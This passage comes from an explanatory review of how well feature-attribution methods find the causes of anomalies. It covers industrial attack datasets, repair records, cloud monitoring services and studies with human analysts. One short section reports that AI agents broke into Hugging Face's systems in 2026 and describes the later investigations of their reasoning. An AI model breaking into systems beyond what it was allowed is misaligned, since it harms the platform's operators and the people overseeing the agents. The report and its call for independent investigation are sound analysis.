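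Fung and colleagues therefore tried an input that starts when the attack starts, so that it contains 50 steps of disturbance and as few side effects as possible. The table gives the AvgRank for both timings (lower is better).

| Network and timing | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, first alarm | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
| Convolutional, from attack start | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.112 |
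| GRU, first alarm | 0.141 | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.242 |
| GRU, from attack start | 0.146 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.083 |
| LSTM, first alarm | 0.171 | 0.248 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| LSTM, from attack start | 0.177 | 0.192 | 0.171 | 0.107 |

With this timing, LEMNA was the best method for all three networks. Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution methods in general beat raw errors when the input starts with the anomaly, but their results support this mainly for LEMNA. SHAP and the saliency map did only about as well as raw errors.

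Operators can't use this timing directly because they don't know when the attack began, but they may not need to. The convolutional network detected 52 of its 103 manipulations within the first 50 time steps, and LEMNA's AvgRank on those was 0.388. On the 51 detected later, LEMNA's AvgRank at the alarm was 0.101. This comparison is rough because the two groups contain different attacks, but it suggests that LEMNA's main problem was too little data from the attack, which an operator can fix by waiting a minute and running the method again.

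Raw errors also did better on the late detections. For manipulations that the convolutional network detected after 100 steps or more, their AvgRank was 0.095, almost the same as LEMNA's 0.096. Their AvgRank was lower, and so better, than LEMNA's on the GRU's late detections (0.087 versus 0.124), but higher on the LSTM's (0.149 versus 0.114). So waiting helps LEMNA, but doesn't always make it better than raw errors, which take no extra computation.

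The strongest case for attribution comes from attacks that the detector missed. When the input started at the attack, raw errors had an AvgRank of 0.334 on the manipulations that the convolutional network missed. LEMNA did better, with 0.106, about as good as on the manipulations that the network detected. If investigators learn of an attack only because a tank overflows, they could use the logs to estimate when it started and LEMNA to look for the manipulated component.

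### Manipulations that are hard to trace

Small manipulations were harder to trace with every method. Manipulations in the water systems ranged in size from 0.06 standard deviations, well within normal variation, to 91. For the convolutional network, the correlation between AvgRank and the logarithm of the size was −0.34 with raw errors and −0.54 with LEMNA. Fung and colleagues point out that the methods work best on large manipulations, where operators need the least help because the changes tend to be obvious anyway.

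The type of component mattered as well. These are the AvgRanks for the convolutional network with the input starting at the attack.

| Method | Sensors | Actuators with continuous values | Actuators with distinct states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

Some actuators have distinct states, such as a valve that is either on (1) or off (0). The attribution methods treat such values as if they could vary smoothly, and Fung and colleagues think this is why the methods do badly on these actuators. A gradient measures the effect of changing the valve's value from 1 to 0.99, which can't happen in the plant. Integrated gradients had a similar difficulty with words.

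Manipulated components also seemed harder to find when several were manipulated at once. With the convolutional network, LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.070 for single manipulations and 0.252 for simultaneous ones. However, all the simultaneous manipulations came from the water systems, while the single ones included all 89 from the simulator. Part of the gap may be because the simulated plant was easier.

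An attacker can also disguise a manipulation by adding a fixed amount to a sensor's real reading, which preserves its natural noise, or by raising the reading gradually, instead of holding it at a constant false value. Fung and colleagues simulated all three manipulations on every sensor and compared the five cases in which all three networks detected every version. The convolutional network took an average of 200 seconds to detect the constant value, 694 for the added amount and 1,232 for the gradual rise. LEMNA's AvgRank worsened from 0.117 to 0.423 and then to 0.551, which is no better than random order. The AvgRank for raw errors worsened only from 0.075 to 0.140 and then to 0.147. Five cases are very few, but the gap is large, and real attackers have good reason to disguise their manipulations.

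### Combining the rankings

Raw errors do better on some manipulations and attribution methods on others, so Fung and colleagues tried combining them. They normalized the raw error, the saliency score and the LEMNA score, then added the three with equal weight for sensors. For actuators, where raw errors do badly, they multiplied the saliency and LEMNA scores by a factor $\beta$ before adding. The best $\beta$ was between 1.5 and 3.25, depending on the dataset and timing.

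The combination beat each of its parts at most time steps, whether the researchers counted time from the start of the attack or from the alarm. With $\beta = 2.5$, its rankings were most accurate 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, which is another reason to wait. The researchers chose $\beta$ and the delay using the same manipulations they report results on, so another plant might need different settings. But giving the attribution methods some extra weight helped for actuators in all three systems.

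### Comparing with similar normal conditions

Mishra and colleagues' method, conditional attribution, changes the baseline. It estimates how far the anomaly score would fall if one sensor behaved as it normally does when the other sensors read as they do now.

The earlier plant with two gauges shows why this can help. Flow there is normally twice the pump speed, but the broken speed gauge reads 7 instead of 5, while the flow gauge correctly reads 10. Suppose the average speed in normal running is 3 and the anomaly score is the size of the gap between the flow and twice the speed, which is now 4. Replacing the speed with its average changes the expected flow from 14 to 6, so the gap is still 4 and the broken gauge gets no credit. If the replacement instead comes from normal periods when the flow was 10, the speed becomes 5, the gap disappears and the broken gauge gets full credit.

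With only two gauges, the flow gauge also gets full credit, because changing its reading to 14 would match normal periods with a speed of 7. A second flow meter that also reads 10 breaks the tie, because replacing the speed makes all three readings consistent, while replacing the first meter's reading leaves the speed in conflict with the second meter.

In symbols, let $W$ be the anomalous window of readings, $f(W)$ its anomaly score and $W_{-j}$ the readings of all sensors except $j$. The method finds $K$ normal windows $W'$ in which the other sensors behave most like $W_{-j}$, and computes

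$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{W'}\bigl[f(W) - f(W_{-j},\, W'_j)\bigr].$$

This is feature ablation with a baseline that depends on the circumstances. The main experiments use $K = 3$ and windows of 50 time steps. A SWaT window therefore contains 2,550 numbers, and irrelevant fluctuations can dominate the distance between two windows. Mishra and colleagues compress each window before comparing it with others, either to 8 numbers with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a type of neural network, or to 10 numbers with UMAP, which keeps similar windows close together.

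They also prove that switching from ordinary to conditional replacement changes a sensor's score by at most a constant times the distance between the sensor's overall distribution and its distribution given the other sensors. The choice therefore has little effect on the score of a sensor that is nearly independent of the others. The bound doesn't show which kind of replacement is better at finding causes.

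Conditional attribution also fails on the clogged filter. The tank level there falls below anything in the normal data, so replacing it with a value from any normal window lowers the anomaly score a lot, and the tank still ranks first instead of the filter.

Mishra and colleagues tested the method on SWaT and on MSDS, a recording of 10 measurements from a distributed computing system. The table gives recall, with random order added for comparison. They classify the first four methods as causal. ShaTS is a version of the Shapley value for time series.

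| Method | SWaT, top 3 | SWaT, top 5 | SWaT, top 10 | MSDS, top 3 | MSDS, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-Diagnosis | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 26.6% | 45.2% |
| RCD | 0% | 0% | 30.0% | 57.3% | 98.4% |
| CIRCA | 0% | 0% | 30.0% | 86.0% | 91.7% |
| AERCA | 29.0% | 33.0% | 45.5% | 90.8% | 97.4% |
| SHAP | 5.5% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 31.1% | 46.7% |
| ShaTS | 39.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% | 91.5% | 98.6% |
| Conditional, VAE | 53.7% | 60.1% | 69.4% | 94.8% | 100% |
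| Conditional, UMAP | 48.1% | 52.3% | 63.8% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Random order | 5.9% | 9.8% | 19.6% | 30% | 50% |

MSDS is an easy test. It has only 10 variables, so every method has 100% recall in the top 10, and several come close in the top 5. The methods differ much more on SWaT, where conditional attribution has a clear lead.

Two of the causal methods, RCD and AERCA, never had a true cause in their top five on SWaT. Both have to learn causal relationships from data, which is hard with 51 components that all respond to one another. SHAP did no better than chance on either dataset. It did clearly better than chance in the experiments of Fung and colleagues, but they used it to explain only the prediction of the feature with the highest error. A poor score for SHAP may therefore be due more to how researchers applied it than to Shapley values themselves.

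The comparison leaves out raw-error ranking, which beat SHAP at the first alarm in the earlier study. Conditional attribution's lead over ShaTS is also less certain than it looks, because the percentages come from only 36 attacks. With the VAE, conditional attribution put every manipulated component in the top three for 17 attacks, only some of them for 5, and none for 14. Its lead of 14 percentage points over ShaTS amounts to about five attacks. It still led by 8 to 9 points with four other anomaly detectors.

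The recall figures also don't show how much of the improvement comes from conditioning. Mishra and colleagues compare similar normal windows with randomly chosen ones only in example heatmaps, where using random windows wrongly flags more features. Running the method on the same 36 attacks with random windows would have measured the effect of conditioning.

### Whether conditional attribution solves the timing problem

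An operator can run conditional attribution on any window without knowing when the attack began. The method can also replace a sensor's value at a single time step instead of over the whole window, which gives a map of when each sensor contributed to the anomaly score. An operator could in principle use this map to estimate when the attack began, but Mishra and colleagues don't compare such estimates with the recorded start times.

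The paper's harmonic mean of earliness and persistence, described earlier, was 0.50 for the top three on SWaT with both versions of conditional attribution, compared with 0.42 for ShaTS and 0.06 for SHAP. But this measure counts the delay from the recorded start of the attack, not from the alarm. A method could score well by ranking the right sensor first before the alarm, when nobody is using the ranking yet, and later ranking it below sensors that only show symptoms. The paper gives no separate result for the moment of the alarm, so it doesn't show whether conditional attribution avoids the problem that Fung and colleagues found.

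The results for different window lengths suggest that the problem remains. With the VAE, recall in the top three was 59% for windows of 5 time steps, 54% for 50 and 29% for 200. Longer windows probably contain more of the plant's reaction. But the harmonic mean fell from 0.50 to 0.44 when the window shrank from 50 steps to 5.

### When the label is a repair

In SWaT and WADI, the label is the component that somebody manipulated. After an ordinary breakdown, the best available record of the cause is often the repair. In *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025) published data from 93 substations that deliver heat from a shared network to buildings. The data include 73 customer-reported faults that, according to service records, were confirmed and corrected.

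A successful repair is good evidence of a cause, but repair records are not always precise. Roelofs and colleagues had to infer some fault types from short descriptions and the data, and they tell users to treat the fault labels as expert estimates. Faults that leave customers without enough heat are also more likely to be recorded. A fault that only wastes energy may go unnoticed, so it can be present in data a benchmark counts as normal.

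To look for causes, they use ARCANA, an attribution method for autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction indicates an anomaly. ARCANA searches for a corrected input $\tilde x$ that minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\tfrac12\,\lVert \tilde x - \mathrm{AE}(\tilde x)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \tilde x - x\rVert_1,$$

where $x$ is the actual input, $\mathrm{AE}(\tilde x)$ is the reconstruction of the corrected input and $\alpha$ is 0.8. The first term is small if the autoencoder reconstructs the corrected input well. The second term penalizes changes to the readings and favours changing only a few of them. Features that need the largest corrections rank highest. The method therefore assumes that a fault disturbs few features, which is doubtful once its effects have spread.

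Roelofs and colleagues describe three cases in detail.

| What was wrong | Highest-ranked feature |
|---|---|
| Hot-water controller set to night mode | Temperature setpoint for the hot-water circuit |
| Defective pressure regulator | Flow on the network side |
| Malfunctioning pump that fills a storage tank | Temperature at the top of the tank |

In the first case, the top feature is almost the fault itself. The setpoint dropped to 10 °C and returned to 65 °C when someone reset the controller. In the other two, the top feature is a symptom. The low tank temperature received 55% of the total importance, although the fault was in the pump. A technician who knows the system could still find these rankings useful, because intermittent zero flow is typical of a failing pressure regulator.

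Calculating top-k accuracy for such data requires first deciding which features count as correct for each repaired part. If only a direct measurement of the part counts, a method will fail whenever the part has no sensor, but if any related reading counts, pointing to the cold tank is a success. The same ranking could therefore score 0% or 100%. Roelofs and colleagues report that their preferred model detected 60% of the faults before the customer complained, but they report no localization score.

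### When the label is an expert's opinion

If there is no record of a manipulation or repair, researchers can ask people who know the system. For a blast furnace with more than 100 sensors, Mishra and colleagues report that process engineers judged that heatmaps highlighted the right groups of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they evaluated. The paper gives no count. The test would have been stronger if the engineers had named the causes before seeing any heatmaps.

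This kind of evaluation can be lenient. In *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024), Tonini, Vandin and colleagues trained a random forest to separate a paper-making machine's anomalous readings from its normal ones, then gave the five most important of 119 variables to experts from the manufacturer. The experts concluded that the machine had overheated while drying the paper. When the researchers smoothed the data and repeated the analysis, three of the five variables changed, but the experts reached the same conclusion.

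That consistency is reassuring if the aim is to help an expert. But it also makes the experts' approval a poor way to compare rankings, since they approved two quite different lists. No ranking could have included the true cause here, because the data contain no variable for overheating.

Tonini and colleagues also tested their approach on SMD, a collection of recordings from an internet company's servers. Each recording has 38 variables, and the dataset lists the ones responsible for each anomaly. For five long anomalies on one machine, they selected the highest-ranked variables, taking as many as the dataset lists. With the random forest, 82.1% of the selected variables were on the dataset's list. With logistic regression, a simpler model, 79.1% were.

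These figures are less impressive than they seem, because picking variables at random would give an overall agreement of 52%. Of the 38 variables, the dataset lists 7, 31, 8, 14 and 7 as causes of the five anomalies, so most choices for the second anomaly would be correct. Without that anomaly, the random forest's agreement is 69% (25 of 36), compared with 26% by chance. The method does find many of the listed variables, but the test covers only five anomalies on a single machine.

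It's also doubtful that 31 variables on one server are all root causes. A single overloaded process could easily disturb memory use, network traffic and disk activity at once. If the list includes symptoms like these, a high score shows only that the method finds abnormal variables. A method that ranked the true cause first and the symptoms near the bottom would score badly.

### When researchers calculate the answer

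*Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth* (2024), from Ben-Gurion University, avoids doubts about human judgement by building its benchmark from digital circuits. It introduces anomalies into truth tables, which list a circuit's output for every combination of inputs, and an algorithm calculates which features are influential in each anomaly. The benchmark measures how correct and how robust each explanation is.

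The influential features of an anomaly can be calculated without relying on an expert. For example, an AND gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1 and the recorded output is 1. Changing either the first input to 1 or the output to 0 would make the row normal, but changing the second input would not. By this reasoning, the first input and the output are the influential features.

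But the row alone can't show whether the first input's wire or the gate itself is broken. Such a label identifies the values that make a row abnormal, so testing a method against it is closer to testing faithfulness than to searching for a physical fault. A method that fails on these circuits has probably misread a simple anomaly. But the circuit test doesn't require a method to distinguish a disturbance from its consequences, so one that passes may still rank the tank above the filter.

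### Cloud services with a known causal graph

Cloud applications suit causal methods better than water plants do, because engineers can often obtain the causal graph. An application consists of many services that call one another, and the system can record which service calls which. If a shop's front page calls a payment service, a slow payment service makes the front page slow. The effect travels in the opposite direction to the call, so reversing the arrows of the call graph gives a causal graph.

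PetShop, a benchmark from Hardt and colleagues, provides such a graph. Nagalapatti and colleagues tested IDI, their method based on resetting candidate causes to their usual values, on PetShop and on synthetic data. They report that it found the true root causes more accurately than nine existing methods. In the synthetic experiments, they also varied how complicated the relationships between variables were and found cases where the older counterfactual approach did better.

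A known graph narrows the list of possible causes before a method calculates anything. Suppose an application has 40 services and the graph shows that only six, including the front page itself, could have slowed the front page. Choosing at random from those six instead of all 40 raises the chance of being right from 2.5% to 17%. A simple ranking therefore needs the same six candidates for a fair comparison with a causal method. Success with a known graph is also consistent with the poor results of RCD and AERCA on SWaT, where the methods had to work out the relationships themselves.

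Nagalapatti and colleagues use a stricter definition of a root cause than any component that was disturbed. In one of their examples, a target equals $x_2 + 0.01x_4$. Raising $x_4$ by 100 raises the target by only 1, so resetting $x_4$ would not end a large anomaly in the target. IDI therefore rejects $x_4$ as a root cause, but a benchmark that labels every disturbed component as a cause would count this as a mistake. Fung and colleagues reduced this risk by checking that each manipulation in SWaT and WADI affected the physical process. This check doesn't establish that each manipulation caused the alarm, particularly when an attacker manipulated several components at once.

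## Reports from systems in use

Companies that run large models sometimes describe faults they found by monitoring feature importance. These faults arose in real use and were not planted or labelled for a benchmark, so the accounts give some idea of how people use attributions in a real investigation.

### An alert at Google

In October 2019, a monitoring service alerted Claudiu Gruia, a Google engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of people a day. According to Taly and Sato's 2021 post, a feature they call F1 had suddenly lost importance, and the model's accuracy had dropped sharply. After Gruia quickly retrained the model, two other features, F4 and F6, gained importance, and the accuracy recovered. Further investigation showed that an infrastructure migration had greatly reduced F1's coverage, the share of examples that have a value for it.

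The attributions triggered the alert and identified F1. They couldn't identify the migration because it wasn't a feature, so people had to trace F1 back through the systems of the separate team that produced it. A localization test would score this as a success if it counted F1 as the right answer, but no ranking of features could pass if the right answer were the migration.

The alert was also consistent with many explanations. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* lists common reasons for a change in importance, including new data sources, logging changes, seasonal changes in user behaviour and updates to an upstream model.

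The recovery doesn't prove that F1 was responsible, because retraining can adapt a model to almost any lasting change in its inputs. Restoring F1's missing values and running the old model on them would have been a more specific test, but Taly and Sato don't mention doing this.

### Attribution drift and coverage

The post also introduces attribution monitoring as a feature of Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for machine learning. If $a_{ij}$ is the attribution of feature $j$ on example $i$, the service computes the average absolute attribution over $n$ examples,

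$$A_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_{ij}|,$$

and compares it with the value for the training data or an earlier period. A large difference triggers an alert. The difference is in the same units as the prediction, so it gives a rough idea of how much the change matters.

Suppose F1 shifts the prediction by 0.2 on average when present and by nothing when missing. If its coverage falls from 90% to 30%, $A_j$ falls from 0.18 to 0.06. A program that counted missing values would almost certainly have raised an alert too, without calculating any attributions. Its alert would also have been more helpful, because the loss of two thirds of the values is closer to the cause than a drop in the feature's importance.

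The attributions help engineers decide which alert to look at first. If another feature shifts the prediction by only 0.001, the same loss of coverage changes its $A_j$ by 0.0006, compared with 0.12 for F1. But engineers could get the same numbers by calculating each feature's importance once and multiplying it by any later loss of coverage.

Attribution monitoring has a clearer advantage when the relationship between features changes. For example, suppose a model outputs $x_1 x_2$, where each feature is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. At first the two features always match, so the output is 1 in half of the examples, and each feature has an average Shapley value of 0.25 with a baseline of 0. Then a fault makes them always differ. The output and both attributions are now always 0, even though each feature's distribution is unchanged.

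This works only if the model combines the features in a similar way. Taly and Sato note that in a model that just adds up its features, each attribution depends on one column alone, so attribution drift can't reveal a changed relationship. They also warn of false alarms when two attributions drift in opposite directions and the prediction hardly changes. Because $A_j$ uses absolute values, it also stays the same when a feature's attribution flips from +0.2 to −0.2 in every example. Comparing the full distributions of attributions, an alternative that Taly and Sato mention, would detect the flip.

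### Meta's continuous monitoring

At Meta, software can rank features by change in importance without human help. An expert then looks at how far each top feature has moved in rank, where it comes from and what else happened around the same time, and decides what is broken and what to do about it. Vishnampet and colleagues say a program could in principle choose the repairs too, but in practice experts supervise this step to catch false positives.

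They later built a version that runs continuously instead of waiting for a prediction anomaly. It compares a sliding window of recent examples with an earlier one and sends an alert when a feature's importance changes significantly. Its alerts had low precision because it was hard to tell a corrupted feature from a change in how users were responding.

Constant searching also creates many more chances for false alarms. Suppose a system checks 1,000 features every hour and wrongly flags a healthy one 0.1% of the time. It will raise about 168 false alarms a week. If two features break each week and the system catches both, only about 1% of its alerts are correct. An engineer who consults the same ranking only after predictions have gone wrong avoids most of these false alarms.

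Vishnampet and colleagues call their technique "cheap and effective" for monitoring production pipelines, which is hard to reconcile with its low precision. They report a more modest benefit, that investigations take less time because the scores are already available when an anomaly occurs. They don't report how much time this saves or how many incidents the technique has helped resolve. Their main quantitative evidence is still the 11 test cases, which they ran separately.

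Vishnampet and colleagues recreated a real encoding corruption in their tests. After the original fault, engineers added layer normalization, a step that rescales the model's internal values, so that oversized inputs would do less damage. The researchers say they diagnosed that fault, but they don't say whether they used the attribution ranking to do it.

### Monitoring without the model

Outbrain, an online advertising company, monitors its features without running its prediction models. *Drifter* (Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which tracks each feature's coverage, its number of distinct values and its mutual information with the outcome. Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome, such as whether a user will click. It is a kind of importance score, but it describes the data rather than the model, so a feature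 can score highly even if the model ignores it.

Each copy of Drifter needs only two processor threads and less than a gigabyte of memory. Most alerts rely on simple differences between a measurement's current and earlier values, which Škrlj and colleagues found were usually informative enough. They also learned to give Drifter data in nearly the form that the prediction models receive, because the raw records could look fine while a later processing step was damaging them.

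Their main example closely resembles Google's. An important feature that several teams had worked on went missing for a while. Its coverage and mutual information fell together, and the effect on the model's quality became visible slightly later. The mutual information then recovered but varied more than before, which the researchers took as a sign that the process generating the feature had changed.

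This supports the suspicion that Google could have found F1 by monitoring coverage. But it is only one example, and Škrlj and colleagues don't count Drifter's false alarms or compare it with attribution monitoring on the same data.

### Cloud services in 2026

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all offered attribution monitoring to their cloud customers. Amazon's version doesn't use the size of each change as Google's does. It compares the order of the features, using NDCG, the measure with which Budhathoki and colleagues scored rankings of causes:

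$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

Here $a(f)$ is the attribution of feature $f$ in the training data, $f_i$ is the feature that ranked $i$th in training, and $f'_i$ is the feature that ranks $i$th in use. The value is 1 if the order is unchanged, and a value below 0.90 triggers an alert.

AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* illustrates attribution drift with an imaginary college admissions model. In training, the attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for the grade average and 0.05 for class rank. In use they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, which reverses the order. NDCG is 0.69, which triggers an alert.

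NDCG could miss a less dramatic fault. If a broken pipeline removed the grade average and left the other two attributions alone, the order would be SAT score, class rank, grade average. NDCG would then be 0.94, too high to trigger an alert, even though the model had lost its second most important feature. Google's measure would identify the grade average as the feature that changed and show a change of 0.50, whereas NDCG is a single number for the whole model.

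Customers now have fewer ways to buy either version. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI, which supplies the attributions for its monitoring, on March 16, 2026, and will shut it down on March 16, 2027. Amazon closed Model Monitor to new customers on July 30, 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, existing customers can keep using Model Monitor, but the company plans no new features for it. Classmethod (2026) reports that Clarify, the Amazon tool that monitors attributions, closed to new customers on the same date. Microsoft still listed attribution drift among Azure Machine Learning's built-in monitoring signals in December 2025.

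These decisions are poor evidence about whether the method works, because Amazon closed several unrelated machine-learning tools to new customers on the same day, including one for labelling data.

Amazon's suggested replacement is open-source software that mostly compares feature distributions and tracks accuracy. Amazon says the software covers attribution drift, but the migration guide has instructions only for data quality, model quality and bias. By default, one version sends an alert when more than 30% of the features have drifted. In a model with four or more features, a single broken feature can't trigger that alert, however important it is. Another version lets users list critical features and sends an alert if any of them drifts, which would catch a fault like F1's if F1 were on the list.

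### The 2026 Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), outside researchers used conversations with OpenAI staff, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They had other AI agents do much of the analysis. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from past training and evaluation runs. Neither description of the methods mentions feature attribution.

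The outside researchers couldn't query the main model, so they couldn't delete a message from an agent's context and rerun the model, as TracLLM's developers did in their tests. The investigations therefore don't show whether attribution would have helped.

### What these reports leave out

A published success is weak evidence of a high success rate. If a method finds the right feature in only one incident out of ten, a company with 50 independent incidents would still have a 99.5% chance of at least one success to report.

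| | Google | Meta | Drifter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system monitors | Attributions | Ablation scores | Coverage, distinct values, mutual information |
| Evidence from use | One incident | A general statement that it saves time | One incident described in detail |
| False alarms | Not counted | "Low precision", with no figure | Not counted |
| Comparison with another method in use | None | None | None |

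Without a comparison, it is hard to know how much the attributions helped. Taly and Sato say that users of a large service would have suffered without the alert and quick retraining. But the model's accuracy had also dropped, so an accuracy alarm might have gone off soon afterwards. Such an alarm needs the correct answers, which can be slow to arrive, but Meta's advertising system records within minutes or a few hours whether users responded. If Google's recommendation service was similarly quick, the attributions may have saved only a little time.

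These reports also come from people with an interest in the results. Taly and Sato's post appeared 19 days after Google added attribution monitoring to Vertex AI, and it includes instructions for turning the service on. The post is more credible because it lists false positives and false negatives, but it gives no count of how often each occurred. Vishnampet and colleagues and Škrlj and colleagues describe tools that their employers use internally, so they have less commercial reason to promote them, though they are still evaluating their own work.

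### What an incident log would have to record

A company could turn such incidents into a proper localization test by keeping a log under rules set in advance. The log would have to include every failure over a fixed period, even those where nobody looked at the attributions or where the cause was a server or a change in users' behaviour. It would also have to include every alert and its outcome, because precision depends on the number of false alerts.

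For each failure, the software should save the full attribution ranking, the model version, the baseline values and the comparison period before anyone starts to investigate. Otherwise someone could adjust these settings later until the right feature came first. At the same time, the software should save rankings of the features by change in coverage and by change in distribution. These take little computation and would show how often the attributions found something that a simpler check missed.

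Someone who hasn't seen any of the rankings should then determine the cause. The log should record the repair and whether the failure stopped after that repair alone. In Google's case, the log would record what happened when someone restored F1, separately from the retraining. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts investigating serious incidents involving AI agents to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. This access would also let them recalculate a ranking and check a proposed cause.

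The log might have to run for a long time, because only incidents in which one ranking finds the cause and the other misses it help to show which is better. Suppose attribution found the cause in 15 of 20 such incidents and the other ranking found it in 5. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If both rankings found the cause or both missed it in 80% of all incidents, collecting those 20 would take about 100 incidents.

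Even then, the log would show only which ranking was more accurate. To test whether attributions speed up repairs, the company would have to withhold them from engineers in a random half of incidents and compare repair times. Meta already calculates its scores before anyone needs them, so it could run this experiment by hiding them for the first hour of those incidents.

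## Studies with people who have to find the cause

Anyone who answers an alarm has to decide whether it is real and, if so, find out what caused it. A ranking of features may help with one of these tasks but not the other. In the plant with the clogged filter, an operator can confirm that something is wrong by checking the tank level, but the level doesn't show that the filter is the cause. The experiments described below mostly test whether people can tell that something is wrong, which is much easier to score than a search for a cause.

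### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Online merchants often use a model to score each order's risk of fraud, and people review the orders that the model is unsure about. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) had professional fraud analysts review real transactions in three stages. The analysts first saw only each transaction's data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation of the score from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. Half the transactions were fraudulent, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

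The analysts were slowest and most accurate when they had only the data. With the score, they decided faster but much less accurately. Each of the three kinds of explanation recovered some, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

Whether the explanations helped therefore depends on what they are compared with. A merchant that already shows its analysts the score might gain accuracy by adding an explanation, but it might gain more by hiding the score and giving them more time. Practice may explain some of the extra speed in the later stages, but it wouldn't explain the drop in accuracy.

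After each explained transaction, the analysts rated how complete and useful the explanation was and whether it had sped up their decision. They liked LIME least. Jesus and colleagues think this is probably because LIME's explanations varied much less from case to case. Analysts can't learn much about a particular transaction from a method that lists nearly the same features every time.

### A second experiment closer to the real job

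Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, ran a new version of the experiment with the same merchant, the same three analysts and the same explanation methods. This time they found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful.

The researchers had changed the task to resemble the analysts' normal work. As in that work, 15% of the transactions were fraudulent. If half the transactions were fraudulent, analysts used to the lower rate might approve too many, whatever explanation they saw. The analysts could also pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they normally do. Without that option they would have to guess, and an explanation might seem helpful in cases where they would otherwise have asked for help.

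The new experiment also measured success differently. Accuracy counts a missed fraud of $500 and a wrongly rejected order of $20 as one mistake each. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculate the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses, which they call percent dollar regret. If $F$ is the total value of the fraudulent orders that analysts approve, $L$ the value of the legitimate orders that they reject, and $G$ the value of all legitimate orders, their formula amounts to

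$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\alpha F + (\beta + \delta\lambda)L}{(1+\lambda)G}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the cost of each dollar of missed fraud and $\beta$ is the probability that a rejected customer doesn't complete the purchase some other way. The customer's expected future business is $\lambda$ times the value of the order, and $\delta$ is the probability of losing that business.

Suppose $\alpha = 1.5$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$, and the legitimate orders are worth $10,000 in total. Missing the $500 fraud costs $750, and rejecting the $20 order costs $14. Together these losses are 3.8% of the possible revenue of $20,000. An explanation that helped analysts only with small orders could raise their accuracy but hardly change this percentage.

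Amarasinghe and colleagues also added two control conditions, one with random explanations and one with irrelevant ones. If analysts did equally well with made-up importance scores, any benefit of the real ones might come from having a reason to look at the transaction again.

The difference between the two experiments' results is a good reason to distrust conclusions from simplified tasks. But the second experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered. It also can't rule out a small benefit. The analysts made 500 decisions in each condition, up from 200 or 300 in the first experiment. If they are right about 70% of the time, the 95% margin of error for a difference in accuracy between two conditions is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 8 before. The dollar measure is probably less precise, because 500 transactions include only about 75 frauds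 and a few expensive ones can dominate the result. Three people made all the decisions, and they may not be typical.

The merchant's rules may also have made it hard for any explanation to help. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the merchant automatically approves orders that score below 500 and rejects those above 617, unless other rules flag them for review. The analysts therefore mostly saw orders with similar, middling scores. Explaining such a score is less useful than explaining a high-confidence alarm, so the result may not carry over to industrial plants.

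Both experiments at least compare explanations with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that a well-known medical study didn't. In that study, Lundberg and colleagues asked five anaesthesiologists to predict from recorded operations whether a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. The doctors did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither, but nobody tested them with the predictions alone, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

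### Deciding whether to sell a defective model

An engineer may have to judge the model itself, rather than a transaction as a fraud analyst does. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers, in addition to running computational tests of planted bugs. They recruited participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning.

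The participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three attribution methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason. The five conditions were a normal model, a model that had learned to recognize the backgrounds, a model trained on random labels, a model with a randomized top layer, and a normal model classifying breeds that were not in its training data.

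Participants rejected the models with random labels or a random top layer, and the model tested on breeds it hadn't been trained on, mainly because the predictions were wrong. Most could see these errors without a heatmap. The researchers had chosen breeds they knew well and gave participants a short guide to them. The researchers caution that people might rely less on predictions in a field they don't know.

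The model that relied on backgrounds is a better test of the heatmaps. Each breed had its own background in training, such as a canyon for beagles, and the test photographs included the same pairings, so most of the predictions were presumably right. These are the average ratings, where SmoothGrad is a method that averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the image.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
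|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

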